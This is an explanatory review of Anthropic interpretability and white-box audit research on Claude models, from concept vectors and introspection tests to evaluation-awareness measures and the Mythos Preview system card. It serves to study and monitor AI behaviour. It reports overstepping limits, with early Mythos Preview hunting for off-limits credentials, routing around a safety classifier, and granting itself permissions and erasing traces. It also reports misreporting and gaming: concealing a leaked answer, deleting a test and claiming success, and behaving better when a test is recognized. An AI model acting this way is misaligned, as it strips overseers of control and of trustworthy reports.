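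Gurnee and colleagues call the list of features a true but needlessly complicated description, and the curve a simpler one. They could find the curve because they knew the quantity was a count and could generate text with any line length. That approach isn't available for a concept like deception. Others have since looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models, and *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

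Even for this one skill, Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one maximum, how it handles a document whose line length changes, or what it does when the next word consists of several tokens.

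## Later Claude models: concept vectors and written descriptions

Attribution graphs show how features influence one another, but each graph covers one prompt and takes hours to read. For Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers mostly asked the narrower question of what the activation at a given token represents. Answering it doesn't reveal the steps that led to that activation, but it also doesn't require tracing connections, so the researchers could study larger models and longer texts.

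### Vectors from contrasting examples

The concept vector takes the least computation of these methods. Templeton and colleagues had compared it with their features on Claude 3 Sonnet. It is the average activation on texts that involve a concept minus the average on similar texts that don't, so whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. Suppose, using invented activations of two numbers each, that a passage in capital letters gives (3, 5) and the same passage in ordinary type gives (1, 5). The vector for capitals is then (2, 0), and the 5, which might represent the passage's subject, cancels out. Adding (2, 0) to the activations on another text steers the model toward capitals.

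Computing a concept vector can take as few as two runs of the model, while an autoencoder needs long training for every model and layer. But any accidental difference between the two groups of texts being compared becomes part of the vector.

### Injected thoughts in Opus 4 and 4.1

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses concept vectors to test whether Claude models can report on their own activations. Just asking a model what it is thinking proves little, because the model can imitate the many descriptions of thoughts in its training text. Planting a known concept in the activations lets researchers check the model's report against it.

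Lindsey prompted Claude with "Tell me about" each of 50 random words and recorded the activation just before each reply. Subtracting the average activation for other words gave a vector for each word. Lindsey then told Claude that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added a word's vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the reply. In control trials, Lindsey added nothing.

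An answer counted as a success only if Claude reported an injected thought before it mentioned the word. This rule excluded answers in which the vector might have pushed Claude to write the word, letting Claude work out from its own text that something was odd.

The experiments covered nine models that Anthropic had sold to customers, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, the newest at the time. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, none of the nine models claimed to detect a thought. When injected with a vector made from text in capitals, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

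To check whether a vector made Claude more likely to answer yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with no. It did not say yes more often. A vector might also make Claude tend to mention the word, and claiming to detect an injected thought might be the easiest way to do that. In another version of the prompt, Claude could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it had a reason to mention the word either way. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

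The explanation in the prompt mattered. When Lindsey left it out and only asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, Claude appeared to detect the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

With a 20% success rate and no false alarms, a positive report is informative, but researchers could not rely on such reports to monitor a model because the absence of one is nearly useless as evidence. If they injected a concept in half of all trials, a trial without a correct report would still have a 44% chance of containing an injected concept (0.8 out of 0.8 + 1).

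In another experiment, Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated answer, such as "bread", in Claude's place. When asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations before the inserted answer, Claude said the word was intentional and made up a reason. Claude's judgment of whether an answer was its own therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. This effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, at an earlier layer than in the detection test.

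Lindsey took the difference in layers as a sign that separate mechanisms produce the two results. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is a set of narrow circuits, such as one that responds when activations differ from what the context would predict, but the experiments didn't trace any such circuit. In some replies, Claude described an emotional reaction to the injected concept, but Lindsey's test could confirm only that Claude had detected and named the concept. Models never encounter injected vectors in training, so the results may be weak evidence of how accurately Claude describes its activations in ordinary use.

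### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Anthropic published a larger study of concept vectors, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 205,000 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear, and subtracted the average across all emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated differences between stories, they also removed the directions along which activations vary most in neutral text.

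The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation and not only to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great and pain-free after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers.

To find out whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers wrote a list of 64 activities, from formatting tables to defrauding elderly people. They had Sonnet 4.5 choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs, then gave each activity an Elo score, as in competitive chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

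The researchers then steered Sonnet 4.5 with one vector at a time, applying it to the words that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, a gain of 212 points raises an activity's chance of being preferred over one with the same original score from 50% to about 77%, and a loss of 303 lowers it to about 15%. Across the 35 vectors tested, the steering effects closely tracked (r = 0.85) the vectors' original correlations. The researchers also found that emotion vectors influence how often Sonnet 4.5 flatters users, cheats on tasks to earn reward, and resorts to blackmail in tests.

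Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply subjective experience. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current phrase, whether it belongs to the user, to Claude or to a character in a story. The team found no evidence of a lasting mood. They trained a classifier to detect a speaker's persistent emotional state, including emotions the speaker hides. It did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but in ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little emotional content.

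Similar emotions have similar vectors, and the two main axes along which they vary correspond roughly to pleasantness and intensity, as in psychologists' studies of people. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a simple tool for comparing word meanings might have found the same pattern. The steering results are better evidence that Sonnet 4.5 uses these vectors.

In these studies, researchers could only find concepts they had already listed. If a model behaves strangely and nobody knows why, researchers may have no contrasting examples to compare.

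### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions without such a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, each one compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English.

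It consists of two language models that begin as copies of the model under study. One of them, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector. One token in that prompt is a placeholder, and the software replaces its starting vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer writes a description, *z*, of up to about 500 tokens.

The reconstructor is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description but not the original text, then applies a simple learned formula to its own activation at the last token to estimate the original activation.

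Training tries to make the estimate as close as possible to the real activation *h*:

$$L = \lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim AV(h)$$

Here AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and the loss is an average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, then report the variance explained:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{L}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

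The vector $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.50, and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the variance explained would be 0.7.

Two plain copies of Claude cannot learn this from scratch. The verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense, from which the reconstructor learns nothing useful. The researchers therefore began with a summarization task they call a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a short summary of the features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This training alone typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

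The next stage is reinforcement learning. The reconstructor can learn in the ordinary way, because its training program can calculate how each weight affects the error. The verbalizer's output consists of separately chosen words, so this calculation can't pass back through the text. Instead, the program rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. If one description of an activation leads to an error of 0.1 and another to 0.3, training makes the first more likely. A penalty also helps keep the text readable. Both models learn at every step, and the variance explained rises by about the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. The finished versions explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

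The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to make sense. The two models could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carried information. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. The verbalizer could also copy the passage the activation came from instead of describing the activation. It sometimes quotes sentences from the passage, but the training passages are too long to fit in a description.

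The warm-start summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings survived all later training. The descriptions sound like thoughts partly because Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start examples that way, in response to a prompt asking what a language model must be "thinking about". The researchers acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

They checked whether longer training makes the descriptions more informative, using five tasks where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores rose for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the Opus 4.6 version improved from 83% to 86%. It explained less variance than the Haiku versions but did best on four of the five tasks, so variance explained is an unreliable way to compare descriptions of different models.

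### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit from the earlier study of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the line break, before Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit several times.

To test whether this reflected a plan, they edited the description. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, is a vector pointing from the rabbit version to the mouse version. They added it to the real activation at the line break:

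$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number α sets the strength. Using the difference instead of inserting the reconstruction itself cancels out errors that both reconstructions share.

In one sample, the line now ended with "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. At higher strengths, "rabbit" disappeared, but some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. For Opus 4.6, the researchers suspect they may have chosen the wrong layer, that the plan is spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

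The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so it may have just made Opus 4.6 more likely to write about mice. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description at a single token and steered with the difference, Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not name the answer, so the description must have captured something that influenced the choice. However, small changes to the prompt altered the result, and the setup did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

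### Russian answers and a rigged calculator

The autoencoders were most useful when researchers had no theory to test. Early training snapshots of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to be the cause. The autoencoders' descriptions referred to Russian well before "vodka" appeared, and Opus 4.6 still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

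According to the descriptions, the model represented the user as someone whose first language was not English. In five such conversations, each of which switched to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before Opus 4.6 used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

This suggested that the training data might be at fault. If some examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, the model would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found such examples. This finding supports the descriptions more strongly than a steering experiment does, because the descriptions led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model.

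In another case, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and returned to that value. An attribution graph supported this, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 already active while Opus 4.6 read the problem. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus 4.6 gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch at that point, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

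### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. For the rabbit couplet, one quoted the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention.

To see which statements readers can trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the original text. Claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text. True claims also tended to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes, compare factual claims with the original text, and look for support from another method before they rely on a finding.

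On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so training for longer may not reduce it.

These checks work for claims about the text, which anyone can read, but the most interesting claims are about what the model is planning or suspects, which nobody can look up. The verbalizer is a capable language model and could infer a plausible motive that the activation does not contain. A sparse autoencoder is less likely to make this error because each feature's activation comes from a simple calculation. For claims about motives, the editing experiments and the discovery of the faulty training data are better evidence than the accuracy checks.

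### Suspecting a test

Developers care whether a model represents that it is in a test, because its good behavior there may not carry over to real use. Researchers use the term "unverbalized evaluation awareness" for cases where a model represents that it is being tested but its text gives no sign of this. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer in one test without mentioning any suspicion, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

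To measure how common this is, the team took 50 random tokens from Claude's side of each conversation and had a language model grade the description for each. A conversation counted as evaluation-aware if any description indicated a test. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had graded by hand. Anthropic published some of the resulting rates for Opus 4.6, and the paper adds the rate for its internal coding sessions.

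| Conversations | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal sessions with Claude Code | 4% |
| Real claude.ai conversations | under 1% |

On the destructive coding test, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its own text. Of the 16 evaluations the researchers examined, ten had rates above 5%, and in seven of those Opus 4.6 never expressed suspicion.

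A conversation counts as evaluation-aware if the grader flags just one of its 50 descriptions, so the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of conversations would count by mistake. The low rates for real use suggest that such errors are uncommon. Only two of the 50 Claude Code sessions counted, and both were discussions about designing evaluations.

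The researchers also tried to change the model's suspicion to see whether the measure would change too. They steered Opus 4.6 with a concept vector made by contrasting a prompt that says the model is undergoing testing with one that doesn't. Steering toward the vector raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tested, and steering away from it lowered the rate. Then they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. A chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rates fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

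The percentages still don't estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects a test. In the blackmail evaluation, the measure gave a lower rate than the model's own text did, because the 50 tokens taken from a reply of several thousand often missed the passage that mentioned a test. The descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't indicate suspicion either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. Recognizing a benchmark's format is also different from suspecting a trap, and on SWE-bench the descriptions sometimes only named the benchmark.

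### Searching for a hidden goal

The last test used the variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had secretly trained to exploit the biases of reward models. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the single cause of the variant's odd habits by questioning it and examining its internals. Earlier agents had succeeded with sparse autoencoders only when the autoencoders had been trained on the invented documents used to give the variant its goal. For this test, the researchers trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text only.

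Agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, even when they could not search the variant's training data. Without one, they succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder's own training data contained no text about such biases. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the variant, which had been trained on the invented documents, so it probably already contained the relevant knowledge.

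This was a large improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and the setup favored the method in two ways. The team placed the autoencoder just before the middle of the network because Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for the hidden goal there. Descriptions from versions trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued. The new rules may well have been fairer, but they helped agents with access to that evidence.

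The descriptions did not help agents find many more of the individual habits. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

Computing requirements also limit the method. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

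### Words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that takes less compute and describes an activation with a list of single words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but also used other models.

| Model | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | most results, including the blackmail test |
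| Claude Haiku 4.5 | checks of key results; a new training method |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | checks of key results; mental arithmetic; a response to planted search results |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | descriptions of experience; cases from its audit before release |

They also studied two models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave, including the one with the hidden goal.

The method, called the Jacobian lens, asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. A small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token *t* affects the final layer at that token and every later one. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of earlier and later tokens:

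$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates what the activation will contribute to the final layer. The model's usual scoring step then turns that estimate into a score for every word. $J_\ell$ is averaged over prompts because a version computed from a single prompt would also reflect how the model happens to use a concept in that text.

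In the invented model that completes "The capital of France is", the stored vectors were (1, 1) for "Paris" and (2, 0) for "French". Suppose an activation halfway through a deeper version of this model is (0, 1). The logit lens, an older method, scores this activation directly and gives "Paris" 1 and "French" 0. But if later layers typically turn (0, 1) into (1, −1), the Jacobian lens gives "Paris" 0 and "French" 2, so its top word is "French".

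Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, and the researchers call the sparse combinations of these directions the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once. Together they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but they have a large effect on reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

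On 50 such two-step questions, the exchange produced the matching answer in 54% of cases on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether these directions are special, the researchers built concept vectors for the unspoken middle step and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside carried only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space.

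Many abilities do not depend on these directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across many layers, lowered accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification.

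Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it from a small shared store to many specialized systems. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Some important parts of the theory, such as signals that cycle through the same circuits, have no clear equivalent in Claude.

The researchers also used the lens in the blackmail test, where Sonnet 4.5 had attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Early in the prompt, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. In most of the others, it still refused on ethical grounds, so its suspicion of a test explains only part of its good behavior. Unlike the measurements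 on Opus 4.6, this experiment shows that the model's representation of a test affected what it did.

In the model with the hidden goal, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words even when the user asked for 17 times 23. They never appeared on that list in a version of the model without the goal. The researchers counted these two words because they knew what the goal was. An auditor who didn't know the goal would have had to pick them out of a list made up mostly of words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

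The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows that "spider" and "legs" are both present but not how they are related. Its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens is failing there or those layers contain nothing it could identify. They also warn that a well-practiced form of misbehavior might not pass through the J-space.

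Anthropic invited outsiders to comment on the paper. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey, and that the paper was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model.

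## Examining a model's internals before its release

Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's system cards (reports published with its models on their abilities, risks and tests) have included long sections on the models' internals. These sections address a more practical question than the research papers do, which is whether a model behaves well in tests only because it recognizes them.

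### Tests that the model recognizes

Anthropic wrote in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card that the model recognized many of its test environments and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation," a passage reprinted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also found that the model was much better than earlier ones at noticing its situation. According to Fortune (2025), it told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

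The same problem soon led Anthropic to leave some test results out of the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, according to a passage that Willison reprinted. The card omitted the full results of tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku had often written that it was in a test. Because the tests were variations on only three stories, Anthropic assumed that Haiku also recognized them when it didn't say so.

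About 26 pages of the Sonnet 4.5 card cover white-box tests, which use the model's weights and activations and not only its text. Anthropic compared snapshots from different stages of training, probed the activations for representations of being tested, and suppressed those representations to see whether the model behaved worse. It tried the suppression in honeypots, scenarios that seem to offer a chance to misbehave unobserved, and in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

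Logit diff amplification, one way of comparing snapshots, exaggerates whatever a stretch of training has changed. It takes each word's score after the training and adds a multiple of the change since the earlier snapshot. Suppose an ordinary word always scores 0, and an alarming one scores −6 before the training and −5 after it. The alarming word's probability rises from about 0.25% to 0.7%, which a few tests would probably miss. Adding four times the change raises its score to −1 and its probability to about 27%, so the researchers would see it almost at once.

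In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and added the verbalizer, the model that turns an activation into text. Researchers used the verbalizer to find the training examples behind early snapshots' tendency to answer English messages in other languages. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment.

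### The tools for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, 2026, gives the fullest account of a white-box examination. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The company offered it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws. Before giving its staff wide access to an early version on February 24, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, which it had not done for any earlier model.

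| Tool | How Anthropic built it |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Trained on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, in a snapshot from post-training |
| Emotion vectors | From stories about each emotion, as for Sonnet 4.5 |
| Persona vectors | From activations on text by models prompted to act with different personalities |
| Verbalizer | Trained from an earlier version of Mythos Preview |

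Anthropic used these tools on several early versions of the model, so the behavior it describes may not be typical of the final version. Using one autoencoder on changing weights has another drawback, because the researchers found that a feature's effect on behavior often changed during post-training.

### Tracking features through training

Anthropic used the autoencoder to monitor the model's post-training. Researchers first listed the concepts they were worried about: reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), unsafe behavior, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. An automated pipeline produced pairs of contrasting examples to identify the features matching each concept. The researchers then added features that had stood out when they read individual transcripts.

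At intervals during post-training, researchers sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if a feature's value was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set. A program based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those with an innocent explanation, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. The researchers read the most worrying groups themselves.

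The sorting matters because a top-1% threshold flags many harmless transcripts. If there were 50 independent features, for example, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one. The researchers therefore relied on Claude to choose which transcripts from a new Claude model's training to read. They could find only concepts that were on the list or that someone had already noticed.

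Anthropic describes three of the many episodes that the pipeline flagged:

- Mythos Preview searched the file system for material about how its task would be scored, and eventually found it. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search.
- It could not complete a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it used others that it was not supposed to use. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active while it considered this and did it.
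- A bug had left it without a tool that it needed to carry out a request, and it got around the gap. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active.

The third episode shows why a developer might want to look at activations even when the answer is correct. An ordinary grader would have rewarded the model's solution because it was valid. But the model represented the act as wrong, and Anthropic worried that rewarding it would teach the model to ignore implied restrictions in general. The worry is reasonable, since in OpenAI's experiments, training GPT-4o on bad car advice made it broadly malicious.

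Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the pipeline had found, but never used feature activations directly as a training signal. Doing so would be risky, because a model penalized whenever its deception feature was active could learn to represent deception in a way that the autoencoder no longer detected, instead of learning to behave honestly. The developer could not easily tell which had happened.

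### What the text left out

The researchers also examined sessions in which early versions of Mythos Preview had overstepped. In one, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a signature. The model lacked the credentials for this and searched for them in places that were off limits. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first looked in one of these places and strengthened as the search continued. The verbalizer's descriptions included the words "longshot" and "risky". Features for persisting after failure and for changing approach were also active, and a feature that responds to words such as "jackpot" strengthened with each partial success.

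Anthropic concluded that the model had represented its actions as unsafe, but found no clear evidence that the model had represented them as wrong. Anthropic speculated that the model's drive to finish the user's task had outweighed its assessment of the risk.

In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script. The model wrote that it agreed with the classifier, then planned a way around the block. The classifier caught the workaround too, and the model then wrote a script without the setting. While the model was writing its plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. These features look like signs of a hidden intention to deceive, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the workaround as a legitimate way to do the task. Anthropic suggests that the features tracked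 the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. That is plausible, and it means that an active "evasion" feature does not by itself prove bad intent.

The activations were most informative when they helped to distinguish an accident from what the model did afterward. In one case, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the mistake was real. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked value without disclosing its source and chose a margin of error that would not look suspicious.

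The model had reasoned openly about that margin of error, so a careful reader of the transcript could have caught the cover-up without interpretability tools. The activations added information about its timing. In a second cover-up, the model gave itself permissions it was not meant to have and then removed the traces. It left a comment with a technically plausible explanation for the removal, but features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it worked. Anthropic had not seen such cover-ups in the final version.

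The evidence that the model was thinking about its grader is weaker. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its text never referred to grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to it on roughly 10% of the tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this".

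The autoencoder had no active feature for graders during this episode. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because the theme recurred over so many tokens. It suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. But the model had read in the task's instructions that most of its reward would come from making the tests pass. The verbalizer might have inferred the rest from an activation that represents only those instructions. Anthropic did not test whether the representation affected what the model did.

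### Calm before the damage

To find out which representations affect behavior, the researchers collected real sessions in which the model had taken a destructive step, such as deleting files or changing a live database without permission. They cut off each transcript just before that step, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue it many times, and steered the model with different vectors.

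Steering with the vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less likely, as did persona vectors such as "cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist". The pattern arose because the positive emotions made the model less likely to stop and reason before it acted, while the other vectors made it more likely to do so. Even without steering, in otherwise similar sessions, positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think, so an alarm for anger or distress would have tracked the wrong emotions.

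Features for misconduct were also hard to use for controlling the model's behavior. The researchers returned to the session where the model had searched for credentials and steered it with a feature for unsafe and risky code. Turning the feature down stopped the search, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the search, because the model detected the danger and refused. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made misconduct more common, and a larger one led to refusals.

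Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature represents both the forbidden act and its bad reputation. A weak activation makes the model consider the act, and a strong one also activates whatever leads the model to refuse. As support, the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The similarity was slight, however, with a cosine of 0.13 for the closest vectors. For monitoring, the result means a strong activation can precede either misconduct or a refusal.

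The researchers had less success in finding the source of the misconduct. They cut off flagged transcripts just before the bad step and compared how the pretrained base model and the final model continued them. Post-training had increased cheating on tasks and overeagerness the most, and had modestly reduced deception and destructive actions. The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data for key phrases did better, turning up examples that had rewarded nearly the same behavior.

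### Suppressing the representation of a test

Anthropic used its automated behavioral audits to measure how often Mythos Preview represented that it was in a test. In these audits, another model plays the user and invents awkward situations. The researchers removed conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, then used the verbalizer to describe the activation at the last token before each of Mythos Preview's replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write.

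Of the audit turns, 83.0% showed no sign of evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed a clear sign, usually without any mention of it in the text. Only seven (0.3%) of about 2,700 turns from 465 real coding sessions inside the company showed a sign. The gap suggests that the measure responds to something real about the audits, although Anthropic warns that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

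A rate of 7.6% per turn is larger than it looks, because the model's suspicion in one turn can affect the rest of the conversation. If turns were independent, a four-turn conversation would have a 27% chance of containing at least one such turn. Unverbalized awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations. The rates were particularly high in scenarios about resisting shutdown, acting with great autonomy when the stakes are high, and finding evidence of wrongdoing, where a developer most needs a realistic test. The model's alignment scores in those scenarios were not obviously different from its scores elsewhere.

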